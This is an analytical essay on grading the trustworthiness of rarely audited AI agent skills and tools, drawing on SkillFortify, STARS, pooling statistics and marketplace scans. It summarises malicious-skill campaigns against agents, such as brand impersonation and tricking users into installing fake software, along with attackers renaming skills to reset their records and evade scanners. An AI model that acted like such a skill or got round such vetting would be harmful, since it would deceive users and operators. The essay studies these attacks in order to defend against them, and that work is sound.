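Agent skills are packages of instructions or code that give an AI agent a new ability, and anyone can publish one. Early in 2026, attackers uploaded malware to the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that one security firm found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed. A wider scan of 98,380 skills across several platforms confirmed only 157 as malicious, so the danger of an unknown skill depends heavily on where it comes from. Bhardwaj also quotes Cisco's warning about its own scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk".

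Bhardwaj's scheme, SkillFortify, scores each skill from 0 to 1 on four signals and averages them with these default weights:

| Signal | Weight | Score for a brand-new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance (who published it) | 0.3 | 0 if anonymous and unsigned, 1 if fully verified |
| Behaviour (result of code analysis) | 0.3 | 1 if the analysis finds nothing |
| Community (use, age and reviews) | 0.2 | 0 |
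| History (past security problems) | 0.2 | 1, because the record is clean |

The community signal puts the burden of proof on the skill, so a skill that nobody has used gets no points. The history signal does the opposite and gives full marks for an empty record. Each signal is worth 0.2, so a new skill loses 0.2 for having no users and gains 0.2 for having no history.

The levels built on the score are therefore less strict than they sound. Bhardwaj describes the lowest level as the default for newly discovered, anonymous skills. But if such a skill passes the code analysis, it scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which meets the threshold for "community verified" even though no community has seen it. A new skill from a fully verified publisher scores 0.8, enough for the top level. On Bhardwaj's own benchmark of 540 skills, the published accuracy figures imply that the analysis missed 20 of the 270 malicious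 ones. Any of those 20 that depends on no other skill could reach "community verified" on its first day.

In SkillFortify, a skill's trust score halves about every 69 days without an update, and the decay starts over after each update. An auditor who follows the strict rule about versions would instead discard the old audits when the component changes. A stable, seldom-used tool therefore loses trust in SkillFortify, even though its audit record is still worth keeping because the tool hasn't changed.

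Popularity is a doubtful substitute for evidence. *SkillTester* (2026) treats usage rankings as useful for finding skills but not reliable for judging their usefulness or security. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) did find almost no critical problems among the 100 most popular skills on one site, compared with a rate of up to 10.9% in an open registry. However, the researchers scanned only the top skills on the first site and call the comparison difficult.

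*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds risk instead of withholding credit. Before each call, the system computes a risk score from what the skill can do, where it came from and the current request. Unverified origin has a risk weight of 0.3396, compared with 0.0896 for official skills and 0.0630 for community ones. The part of the score that does not depend on the request can be at most 0.40.

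With the default settings, the cap makes this a mild penalty. A skill at the cap adds only about 0.55 to the final score after rescaling and weighting. That is well above the 0.10 threshold for asking for confirmation or a second review, but below the 0.70 threshold for blocking the call. An unknown skill may have to wait for a reviewer, but the system refuses it only if something about the request also looks dangerous. This is close to the conservative Bayesian idea, because the system doesn't assume the skill is malicious, and the skill's remaining credit has to come from somewhere else.

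### What the penalty costs

Stricter treatment stops legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues compared two policies that ranked calls by risk equally well but intervened at different risk thresholds. On attacks of a kind absent from the training data, the stricter policy caught 52% of malicious calls, compared with 16% for the other. It also blocked 34% of legitimate calls, while the other blocked none, and task completion was 51% instead of 89%. On familiar attacks, it caught 24% of malicious calls instead of 2%, and task completion was 73% instead of 92%. The stricter policy also gave more weight to the request and less to the skill, so these figures show the effect of blocking more readily in general, not the effect of a penalty on unknown origin alone.

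The objection is most serious for components designed to run rarely. A tool that shuts down a runaway agent might run twice a year. At that rate, 299 audits of real use would take about 150 years, and a platform that disables ungraded components would disable the shutdown tool before it was needed in an emergency.

Defenders reply that withholding credit from a component is different from removing it. The operator can leave the shutdown tool switched on and write the safety case as if it were absent. The safety case then holds whether or not the tool works, and a working tool makes the system safer than stated. Defenders can also point out that IEC 61508 has per-use limits because some safety functions run so seldom, and that it still requires evidence for those functions. Engineers trigger them on purpose and keep them simple enough to verify. This reply is convincing when the rest of the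 system is safe enough without the tool. Otherwise, the operator has to find the evidence or give up the claim.

A blanket penalty can also send work to the wrong component. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) considers systems that send every task to the AI agent with the highest overall trust score, and so fail to use specialists for the tasks they do best. Suppose the platform in the invented example also has a text editor with 10,000 clean audits, all for fixing grammar. If the penalty on the redaction tool diverts its 50 documents a month to the editor, and the editor misses a name in one document out of ten, there will be five leaks a month. The redaction tool might have caused one every two months.

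Applying the burden of proof consistently would prevent this mistake. The editor's grade covers grammar, so the editor, like the redaction tool, is ungraded for redaction. The operator would have to compare the two on redaction alone, where the redaction tool has 12 clean audits and the editor has none.

But as *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* acknowledges, grading each component separately for each kind of task leaves fewer audits for each grade, because an agent may have done any one kind of task only a handful of times. If the operator wanted separate grades for ten types of document, each type would come up about five times a month. Earning the 1% grade for each type would take five years, even if staff audited every use.

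Operators can partly escape the loop in which a penalty reduces use and so delays the audits that could lift it. *LiSA* describes a version of this problem in its own system, where earlier decisions about which rules to apply affect what evidence arrives later. The system partly corrects for this by periodically re-evaluating its stored rules offline, whether or not it has been using them. The redaction tool's operator could do something similar by running the tool on real documents in the background while a person does the redaction that counts. The operator would then collect audits at the full rate of 50 a month even while the tool had no credit, and 287 more clean ones would take just under six months.

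## Whether evidence about similar components can fill the gap

Both the average behind a neutral default and much of the 80% confidence that starts a conservative assessment have to come from the records of comparable tools. Supporters of a third position make this borrowing explicit. They let a rarely used component inherit part of the record of similar ones, and they give the inherited part less weight as the component's own audits accumulate. The redaction tool has only 12 audits, but its vendor or other operators may have thousands on tools that do much the same job. But those tools may differ from this one in a way that 12 audits are too few to reveal.

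### How partial pooling works

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between judging each component on its own record and treating a whole group as identical. Survey statisticians have long used it for districts with few respondents, and Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI systems. In its simplest form, the estimated failure probability of one component is

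γz + (1 − γ)m, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

z is the failure rate in the component's own audits, m is the average failure probability of similar components, σ² is the variance of the true failure probabilities among them, and d is the variance in z due to chance alone. With few audits, d is large, so γ is close to 0 and the estimate stays near m, but it approaches z as audits accumulate. If the similar components differ widely, σ² is large and m has little effect on the estimate.

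Suppose comparable tools in the invented example fail 2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For a typical tool with 12 audits, d is 0.02 × 0.98/12, or about 0.0016. Since σ² is 0.0004, γ is about 0.2, and the redaction tool's estimated failure rate is 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.6%, down from 2% before its 12 clean audits.

The operator should not calculate d from the tool's own record. Because that record contains no failures, d would be zero and γ would be 1, so the formula would give a failure probability of 0% with no borrowing. Kawano and colleagues warn that the model's assumptions matter most in the smallest groups, which also borrow the most.

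When each audit result is either a success or a failure, partial pooling amounts to adding imaginary audits, as the neutral default does, but the operator uses data to determine how many to add. If the success rates in a group of components have average m and variance σ², the number of imaginary audits is m(1 − m)/σ² − 1.

| Average of similar tools | Standard deviation | Worth in audits | Estimate after 12 clean audits | Probability that the tool meets the 1% limit |
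|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | 195 | 1.9% | 17% |
| 2% | 2 points | 48 | 1.6% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 0.2 points | 1,243 | 0.5% | 98% |

The probability in the last row would have been 98% even before the tool's first audit, although it looks high enough for a grade. The operator would also need very good records of the other tools. If every tool had the same 0.5% failure probability, their measured failure rates would still show a spread of 0.2 percentage points by chance after about 1,250 audits each. Measuring a real spread that small therefore takes several thousand audits of each tool.

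### How much pooling has helped in AI evaluation

Kawano and colleagues tested their methods on phi-4, a Microsoft language model, using 9,324 questions of 34 types from five benchmarks. They knew whether phi-4 had answered each question correctly, so they could sample a tenth of the results, about 27 per type, and compare their estimates with its true accuracy. Estimating accuracy on each type from its own sample alone gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Pulling all the estimates towards one common average barely reduced the error.

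The best method reduced the error to 5.9 points. It used earlier models' results on the same questions to predict phi-4's accuracy on each type, pulled the estimates towards those predictions, and shared information most between types from the same benchmark. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The better predictor would have been hard to guess, because a small general-purpose model and a mathematics model predicted phi-4's individual answers about equally well, but the general model's averages predicted its accuracy on whole types much better.

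This suggests that an average over "text tools" would help little in grading the redaction tool, but knowing how similar tools handle scans, tables and foreign names might help a lot. However, an error of 5.9 points is too large for judging a 1% limit, and the study does not show how well the method would work on failures that rare. Kawano and colleagues suggest that the method could also produce estimates for groups with no results, but they do not settle when those estimates should be trusted.

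Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, had less success. They predicted how often an AI system would succeed on a new benchmark from at most 31 observed results. They took their starting averages from over 17 million public responses and gave each the weight of two observations. Across 79 pairs of system and benchmark, the prediction error was 0.200, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%. The error was the same when they started from 50% instead of the borrowed average. Increasing the starting average's weight to 8 observations raised the error to 0.209, and a weight of 32 raised it to 0.229.

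This is a weak test of borrowing, because 46 of the 79 pairs had no suitable average for their own model and used an overall average, which is close to 50%. But the weights fit the formula, which gives a group averaging 50% the weight of only two observations if its members' success rates have a standard deviation of 29 points. When results vary that much, even millions of them are little help in predicting the result for the next system and benchmark.

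### Borrowing from a component's other skills

An operator can also borrow from the same component's record on other tasks. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, from June 2026, studies this for AI agents that each have several skills. The estimated success rate for one skill is

(sum of W × n × o)/(sum of W × n)

where the sums run over all the agent's skills, n is the number of observations of a skill, o is the success rate in them, and W is the weight the operator gives that skill. The skill under assessment has a weight of 1.

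A simulation with 12 agents and four skills in two related groups sent each task to the agent with the highest estimated success rate. *Routing loss* was the gap between the chosen agent's true success rate and that of the best agent for the skill. With one observation per skill, the loss was 0.176 when each skill was estimated only from its own evidence and 0.107 when related skills shared evidence. This advantage disappeared as observations accumulated. When the skills were unrelated, sharing evidence at a fixed weight increased the loss by 0.018. Setting the weights from measured correlations between skills avoided this increase, but it requires agents with records in both skills.

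The study also covers 14 real agents on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate apps for everyday tasks such as payments and music. Choosing the best agent for each of seven apps gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for using the best overall agent throughout. The gain of 0.041 comes from keeping separate scores for each app, so it is not evidence for borrowing. Each agent had about 24 observations per app, enough that borrowing would have added little.

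The gain probably overstates even the case for separate scores. The researchers used the same tasks to pick the best agents and to score them, so the gain could not have been negative and some of it may be luck. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

The formula has a flaw that matters most for ungraded components. Suppose that an agent has no observations of the skill in question and n observations of one related skill, with success rate o and weight W. The estimate is then

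(W × n × o)/(W × n) = o

The weight cancels, so the estimate equals the borrowed score however small the weight is. The platform's text editor has 10,000 clean audits for grammar and no audits for redaction. Its estimated success rate at redaction would be 100% whether the operator set the weight at 0.5 or 0.0001, so choosing a smaller weight would not make the estimate more cautious.

When there are no direct audits, the imaginary-audit formula also returns the borrowed average, but the weight still determines how uncertain that estimate is. The agent study's single score does not show this uncertainty.

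The study shows that a dishonest supplier can exploit this borrowing of evidence. The proposed remedy is to let a component borrow evidence for a skill only if it has been directly observed using that skill at least once. This rule removed the entire loss when the component had no direct evidence, but not in every case. The rule is also a weak check on honest components, since a tool that fails half the time has an even chance of passing its only audit.

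### Carrying a record over to new conditions

The component's own past audits are the most natural source of borrowed evidence. If the vendor updates the model inside the redaction tool, or customers start to send a different mix of documents, the operator can discard the old audits, give them partial weight, or count them in full.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to find a value in between. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor starts with these beliefs:

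- with 80% confidence, the car fails in at most 0.01% of driving scenarios in winter
- with 80% confidence, the same holds in summer
- with 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter.

The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most 0.1% of summer scenarios. By the paper's figures, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving would then add little, because it cannot show whether the car is at least as reliable in summer as in winter.

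These confidence levels look too high. The worst-case prior for the redaction tool in the previous section used the same figures (80%, 0.01% and 0.1%) but gives 82.7% confidence after 200 clean tests. That prior can also be made to fit the belief about the seasons, so 84.4% cannot be the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. The paper omits its proof, so the discrepancy is hard to trace, and the ratio of 1,000 to 120 is best treated as approximate.

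In their 2020 study of driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues found that borrowing evidence can even increase the amount of new testing required. The assessor's 90% prior confidence cut the requirement for showing that the car matches human drivers to 69 million miles without a death. Suppose the car completes those miles and the company then moves it to a second city. If the assessor is certain the second city is no worse, the car needs no new driving. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what the first city required.

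Their formula gives the same pattern for the redaction tool. Suppose the old version passed the 1,731 audits needed for the 0.1% claim, and the vendor now releases a new version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean audits of the new version for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 2,420 |
| 90% | about 1,640 |
| 99% | about 290 |
| 100% | none |

Starting afresh without the old record takes 1,731 audits. An operator who is 80% sure the update did no harm would therefore need about 700 more audits with the old record than without it, and one who is 90% sure would save fewer than 100 by using it.

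The comparison is slightly unfair, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because starting afresh assumes that the operator can defend 80% confidence in the new version directly, whereas borrowing assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. A second cause is the worst-case prior, which puts the remaining doubt on a situation in which the old version is almost perfect and the new one barely misses the limit. A long clean record for the old version fits that situation very well, which makes it more probable. Beyond a certain length, each further clean audit of the old version therefore increases the number of audits the new version needs.

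The operator therefore has to find out what the vendor changed before deciding what to do with the old audits. Release notes that describe a new menu might justify 99%, but a newly trained model probably would not.

### What a single pooled rate concealed

An operator who calculates one failure rate for a component across all conditions of use is applying evidence from common conditions to rare ones, and may not realize it. Herd and colleagues avoid this in CUBICS by keeping separate records for weather and light conditions, and their object-detector results show how much variation a single rate can hide.

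The detector was trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and tested on 10,000 images labeled for weather and time of day. It found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in them, or 65.3%. With so many people, the usual margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
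| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The pooled rate describes the detector's performance well on a clear day but badly in fog. If the detector had missed all 22 people in fog, the pooled rate would have dropped only from 65.32% to 65.30%. The poor result in fog is unlikely to be due to chance, since a detector that finds 65.3% of people would find five or fewer out of 22 less than once in 10,000 attempts. But that calculation assumes the 22 results are independent, and some of the people may have stood next to each other in the same picture.

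Herd and colleagues also combined the separate records into one overall estimate, weighting each situation by how often it occurred. The estimated rate was the same as with a single record of all 24,650 observations, but the uncertainty was about 21 times as high. In subjective logic, a record of about 1,150 observations would have that much uncertainty. The single record seemed more precise because it left out how little evidence there was for some situations and how uncertain their frequencies were. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as high.

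Separate records are reliable only if the labels used to sort them are accurate. If 1% of the people in the clear daytime images had ended up in the record for fog at dawn or dusk, that record would have gained 42 observations, almost twice as many as it already had. The estimated detection rate in fog would have risen from 25% to about 50%. In a similar simulation, Herd and colleagues found that even small amounts of misplaced evidence visibly inflated the estimate for a situation with few observations.

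Splitting the record also worsens the shortage of evidence, as separate grades for each type of document would. Ten conditions with two possible values each produce 1,024 situations, and most of them would have no data. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models as a remedy. These bring back partial pooling but still give each situation its own estimate. The estimate an operator sees then depends on how much weight the model gives the overall rate. If the overall rate had been given a weight of 22 observations, equal to the fog record's own, the fog estimate would have been 44%, twice the rate the detector achieved.

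### A provisional judgement or a grade

Evidence from similar tools cannot justify the grade the operator wants, because 95% confidence means that a tool that does not merit the grade can receive it at most 5% of the time. If good records from similar tools persuaded the operator to accept 150 clean audits instead of 299, a tool that fails exactly 1% of the time would get the grade 22% of the time. If the operator accepted the existing 12, that figure would be 89%. The other tools' records do not change these figures, because they do not affect how often this tool fails. Bringing the rate of false grades back down to 5% would take 299 audits, the same number as without the other tools' records.

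Medical statisticians have reached the same conclusion about drug trials, where a false grade corresponds to approving a treatment that doesn't work. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials…*, conclude that outside data usually can't improve a trial's chance of detecting a real effect if the limit on false approvals stays strict. In *Bayesian methods*, researchers who plan to use an earlier trial's data in a new sepsis trial acknowledge that a threshold strict enough to restore the normal error rate would cancel the benefit of the earlier data.

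They still plan to borrow evidence, and regulators sometimes allow it. The same researchers note that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices allows a higher error rate when the borrowed evidence is credible. According to *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, device trials borrow extensively, and the main difficulty is showing that the earlier studies are similar enough. Devices change from one generation to the next, and hospitals differ in their patients and in how they train physicians.

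Borrowing evidence can add a large risk of error. Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026), in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, studied trials that test one treatment in several groups of patients and share evidence between groups with similar results. They found no design that was best in every scenario. Some of their rules for tuning a design capped the chance of wrongly approving the treatment in any one group at 20%, four times what the operator's grade allows.

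An operator could define a different grade, such as "at least a 95% probability that the tool fails in at most 1% of uses, given the records of similar tools". The 98% in the pooling table would meet it. Such a grade is legitimate for a tool drawn at random from the group, but it protects least against the unusual tool that fails far more often than the rest. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists finding compatible sources to borrow from "without erasing rare groups" as an open problem in the field. If the operator publishes such a grade, it needs its own label so that nobody mistakes it for one earned through 299 clean audits.

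A provisional judgement has to meet a lower standard, and borrowed evidence can justify one if the operator has checked that borrowing works. The comparable tools have long enough records for this check. For each of them, the operator can hide all but 12 audits, estimate the tool's failure probability from those 12 and the other tools' audits, and compare the estimate with the hidden audits. If the estimates are usually close, the operator can place some trust in the 1.6% estimate for the redaction tool. If they are often far off, the tools are not similar enough, even if their descriptions suggest they are. The redaction tool should also have some direct audits of its own, recorded separately from the borrowed ones, and the operator should repeat the assessment after every new version.

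Borrowed evidence can still help with a real grade if it improves the measurements and the claim still rests on direct evidence. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes methods that use what several evaluation tasks have in common, such as the same automatic scorer, to get more precise results from few human labels. The results remain valid even if the tasks have nothing in common. The redaction tool's operator could use audits of other tools to learn which kinds of leak an automatic checker misses, then have the auditors focus on those.

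## Whether a lack of audits is itself a sign of risk

The average failure rate of comparable tools is a fair guess for an ungraded tool only if ungraded tools fail about as often as graded ones. If they fail more often, the neutral default is too generous, and so is any estimate borrowed from well-audited tools. If they fail equally often, the only reasons for extra caution are uncertainty and the harm a failure could do. Which of these is true depends on why the ungraded tools have so few audits.

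### Short by chance or for a reason

Statisticians call missing data *informative* when the reason it is missing is related to what it would have shown. Suppose a marketplace lists 1,000 tools and 100 of them are bad.

| Why some tools have no grade | Bad tools without a grade | Good tools without a grade | Share of ungraded tools that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff choose what to audit at random | 50% | 50% | 10% |
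| Users abandon tools that fail | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| Staff audit whatever looks suspicious | 20% | 60% | 4% |

The odds that an ungraded tool is bad equal the odds for tools in general times the ratio of the second column to the third. A missing grade is a sign of risk only when that ratio is above 1. In the last row, a missing grade is a sign of safety, because the bad tools attracted attention and got audited.

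The redaction tool has a short record for two reasons. Staff check only one use in ten, and if they pick it at random, the choice is unrelated to failure. The platform also calls the tool only 50 times a month. That isn't a sign of risk if few documents need redacting, but it is if agents used to call the tool 500 times a month and stopped after a leak. The operator can check the call logs to see whether traffic has dropped. If it has always been this low, the missing grade adds little to what the operator already knew about the tool.

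Low traffic could still cause failures, because engineers mostly repair faults that someone has run into. A fault that affects one document in 500 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a month with 50 uses. In a tool with 10,000 uses a month, it would appear about 20 times. Emergency shutdowns may be an exception because engineers keep them simple.

Rare conditions can be hard even for a component in constant use. The object detector in *CUBICS* found 65% of people on clear days but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. But fog is both uncommon and hard to see through, so the result does not separate the effect of rarity from that of poor visibility.

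### Rarely active features

Features inside a language model offer a more direct comparison. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to split a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. An auditor who relies on a feature needs it to respond to the same meaning in different words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026). They had GPT-4o reword short texts, checked by hand that the meaning had not changed, and counted how often a feature that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase.

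The table gives their results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The smaller autoencoder has 3,072 features and keeps at most 32 active at once. The larger has 12,288 and keeps at most 128.

| Group | Share of inputs that activate the feature | Features in the larger autoencoder | Stayed active, smaller autoencoder | Stayed active, larger autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.5% to 5% | 2,599 | 65.0% | 58.5% |
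| Medium | 5% to 50% | 511 | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Common | 50% or more | 24 | 99.8% | 95.6% |

On a larger set of 1,712 text pairs not used to design the study, rare features in the larger autoencoder stayed active only 46.7% of the time.

The comparison favours common features, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that rarely used components are less reliable. A feature that switched on at random for half of all inputs would still be on after half of all paraphrases, compared with only 2% for a feature that switched on at random for 2% of inputs. The common group also has only 24 members. The order of the other two groups is inconsistent, with medium features doing worse than rare ones in four of the seven GPT-2 settings that Huang and colleagues tried. Some rare features may also track particular words, and these should switch off when a paraphrase removes those words.

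Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the autoencoder's selection rule, which scores every feature and keeps only the highest scorers. Rare features often score just above the cutoff, where a small change in wording can move another feature ahead of them. Active features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Quadrupling the number of features allowed to stay active lowered the rate at which rare ones did so by about 15 percentage points, while quadrupling the total number of features made almost no difference. Training the autoencoder to preserve the order of features near the cutoff raised that rate from 46.7% to 55.5%. In a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features stayed active 93% to 99% of the time even without this training.

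In one model, therefore, rarer components tended to be less reliable, for a reason that engineers could find and partly fix. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives another reason not to blame frequency alone. In a different family of autoencoders, features were less stable on average in autoencoders that had more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each feature was active.

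The study also leaves out the features that most resemble ungraded components. Of the about 11,900 features in the larger autoencoder that were active at least once, nearly three-quarters were active on fewer than 0.5% of inputs. Huang and colleagues excluded these rare features from the averages because they had too little data on each. The platform calls the redaction tool on 0.005% of requests, one hundredth of that limit.

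### How many unvetted skills are malicious

Public collections of agent skills contain many items that nobody has checked. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many are malicious, using 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two sites that index public code without vetting it. Pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious skills, and they ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container baited with fake passwords. Of these, 762 behaved alarmingly, and two reviewers confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected.

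Liu and colleagues call this a lower bound. They sampled 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If the rest were similar, the total would be about 240, or 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off within 60 seconds. If all of those were malicious too, which the study does not establish, the rate would be about 4%.

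One publisher accounts for 85 of the 157, and all 85 use a single template that impersonates well-known brands. Without that publisher, the confirmed rate would be 0.07%. Other counts vary even more.

| Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 98,380 on two indexing sites | 157 | 0.16% |
| 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| 3,984 on ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| ClawHub, according to Cisco | over 800 | roughly 20% |

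The second row comes from *MalSkills* (2026), which found 262 of its 400 in three registries that claim to run security checks. The third comes from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), in which Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports the last figure, which Cisco attributed to a single campaign. The numbers depend on a few busy attackers. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used the same trick, which was to have the user install fake software first.

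None of these counts compares graded skills with ungraded ones. Skills can also fail without malice, as when a redaction tool leaks names because of an honest mistake. A clean record is weaker evidence against malice than against ordinary faults, because a malicious skill can behave well until something triggers it.

The nearest thing to a comparison by popularity is the scan by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which found a critical problem in 13.4% of all ClawHub skills and in none of the 100 most used on another site, skills.sh. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. But the two groups come from different sites, and the researchers used the top 100 to measure their scanner's false alarms, which assumes that those skills are harmless. The gap is much weaker evidence for confirmed malice, since 100 skills drawn at random from ClawHub would include none of the 76 confirmed malicious skills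 about 15% of the time. The researchers warn against using popularity as a proxy for security, because attackers can inflate download counts and several malicious skills had many downloads before their removal.

### What owners gain by having no grade

Even if ungraded components were no worse than the rest today, a generous default could make the group worse. Suppose a marketplace has 90 tools that fail in 0.5% of uses and ten that fail in 8%, for an average of 1.25%. It assigns this average to new tools by default, and 20 honest newcomers do fail at that rate. The owners of the ten bad tools can improve their scores by registering them again under new names. Once they do, the ungraded group has 30 tools with an average failure rate of 3.5%, almost three times the default. Raising the default to 3.5% would not stop them, because it is still below 8%.

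Attackers already reset their records by republishing the same malicious skill under new names and authors, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observed. An owner can also stay ungraded by refusing tests, as some providers did with AILuminate. Their systems may be excellent, but a lack of audits that the owner chose is more likely to be informative about risk than one caused by low traffic.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for people who meet online. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. If nobody can change names, the group can sustain full cooperation by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If people can change names freely, a cheater can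 take the 2 points, return under a new name, and be met with cooperation again.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them in some of their meetings. A good name is then worth more than a new one, so players no longer gain by cheating and starting again. If players stay for ten rounds on average, established players have to cheat newcomers in a little over half of their meetings. Each player then loses about half a point out of a possible ten over a lifetime.

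One objection is that honest newcomers are penalized for cheating they had nothing to do with. Friedman and Resnick agree that this is wasteful, but prove that in large groups where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better as long as players can freely take new names. In their model, established players gain half of what newcomers lose, but when an operator holds a new tool back from important work, nobody gains anything. Friedman and Resnick note that such a slow start, with low stakes at first, is less efficient than dues that go to established players.

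Their result applies only partly to AI components. They treat reputation as a motive for good behaviour rather than a measure of skill. A redaction tool doesn't try harder to protect its reputation, but its vendor might, and the vendor can also rename the tool. A penalty can discourage renaming, but it cannot change how many customers need documents redacted. If the operator keeps one record per vendor and task, regardless of the tool's name, there is little left for the penalty to deter.

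Friedman and Resnick's remedies also make a fresh start harder. One is an entry fee for each new name, though a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor but honest newcomer. The other is an identifier that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, so other users can judge the pseudonym by its record without learning the person's name. Newcomers with such an identifier can be trusted from the start because they cannot escape a bad record by changing names. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a similar remedy for abuse in online communities.

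### Unrated companies and unrated banks

International banking rules treat a missing grade in two different ways. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, in force since January 2023, uses a *risk weight* to set how much of a loan counts towards the capital a bank must hold. In countries that allow external credit ratings for this purpose, the weight is 20% for a loan to a company rated AA– or better and 150% for a loan to one rated below BB–. A loan to an unrated company has a weight of 100%, the same as for BB, with a separate rule for small and medium-sized firms.

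A loan of $100 million therefore counts as $150 million if the company has a very low rating, but as $100 million if it has none. A company that expects a very low rating can make itself cheaper to lend to by staying unrated. Banks must still investigate the borrower and use a higher weight if they find more risk than a rating implies, but the Committee wrote the instruction about higher weights for companies that have a rating.

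A bank lending to an unrated bank must place the borrower in grade A, B or C, which carry basic weights of 40%, 75% and 150%. If its minimum capital requirements are neither public nor available from the borrower, the lender must choose C, the worst grade.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision does not explain the difference in these rules, but a plausible reason is that many companies have no rating simply because they never sell bonds, whereas a licensed bank has regulatory requirements it could disclose. An operator could make the same distinction by treating low traffic as neutral and a vendor's refusal to share test results as a bad sign. Honest newcomers would then avoid most of the penalty for lacking audits, but vendors would have a reason to disguise a refusal as low demand.

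### Auditing a random sample

An operator or marketplace could test whether ungraded components fail more often by picking some at random, auditing every use of them for a fixed period, and comparing their failure rate with that of graded components doing similar work. If graded components are known to fail in 1% of uses, about 900 independent audits of ungraded components would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true failure rate of 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

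Auditing many tools briefly is better than auditing a few at length, because audits of the same tool tend to give similar results. If ungraded tools fail in 2% of uses on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the intraclass correlation is about 0.02. After adjusting for this with the design effect, the operator would need about 1,150 audits across 77 tools at 15 audits per tool, or about 6,300 across 21 tools at 300 per tool. A tool with 50 uses a month reaches 15 audits in about nine days. Fifteen audits would be too few to grade any one tool, but the combined results from all 77 would show whether ungraded tools are worse on average.

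The sample has to be random, because volunteers or suspicious cases would give a misleading average. Auditors should not know which tools already have grades. If an owner refuses, the operator should record the refusal instead of drawing a replacement, since the refusal may itself be informative. Reporting results separately for tools that are new, seldom used, recently renamed or withheld from testing would also help, because the answer may differ between these groups. A single platform may not have 77 ungraded tools, but a marketplace would have plenty.

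The skill studies come close to this design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could have compared popular and unpopular skills within ClawHub, using the same manual review for both. Liu and colleagues sampled the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, but not the 94,093 that matched no suspicious pattern. If they had reviewed 299 of those at random and found none malicious, as many as 940 could still have been malicious at 95% confidence, six times the 157 they confirmed. To rule out another 157 at the same confidence, they would have had to review about 1,800 and find none malicious.

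The result would hold only while the default stayed the same. If the sample showed no difference and the marketplace then adopted a generous default, owners of poor tools would have a new reason to get rid of their records, so the marketplace would have to repeat the test.

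## What to do with an ungraded component in a safety case and in live monitoring

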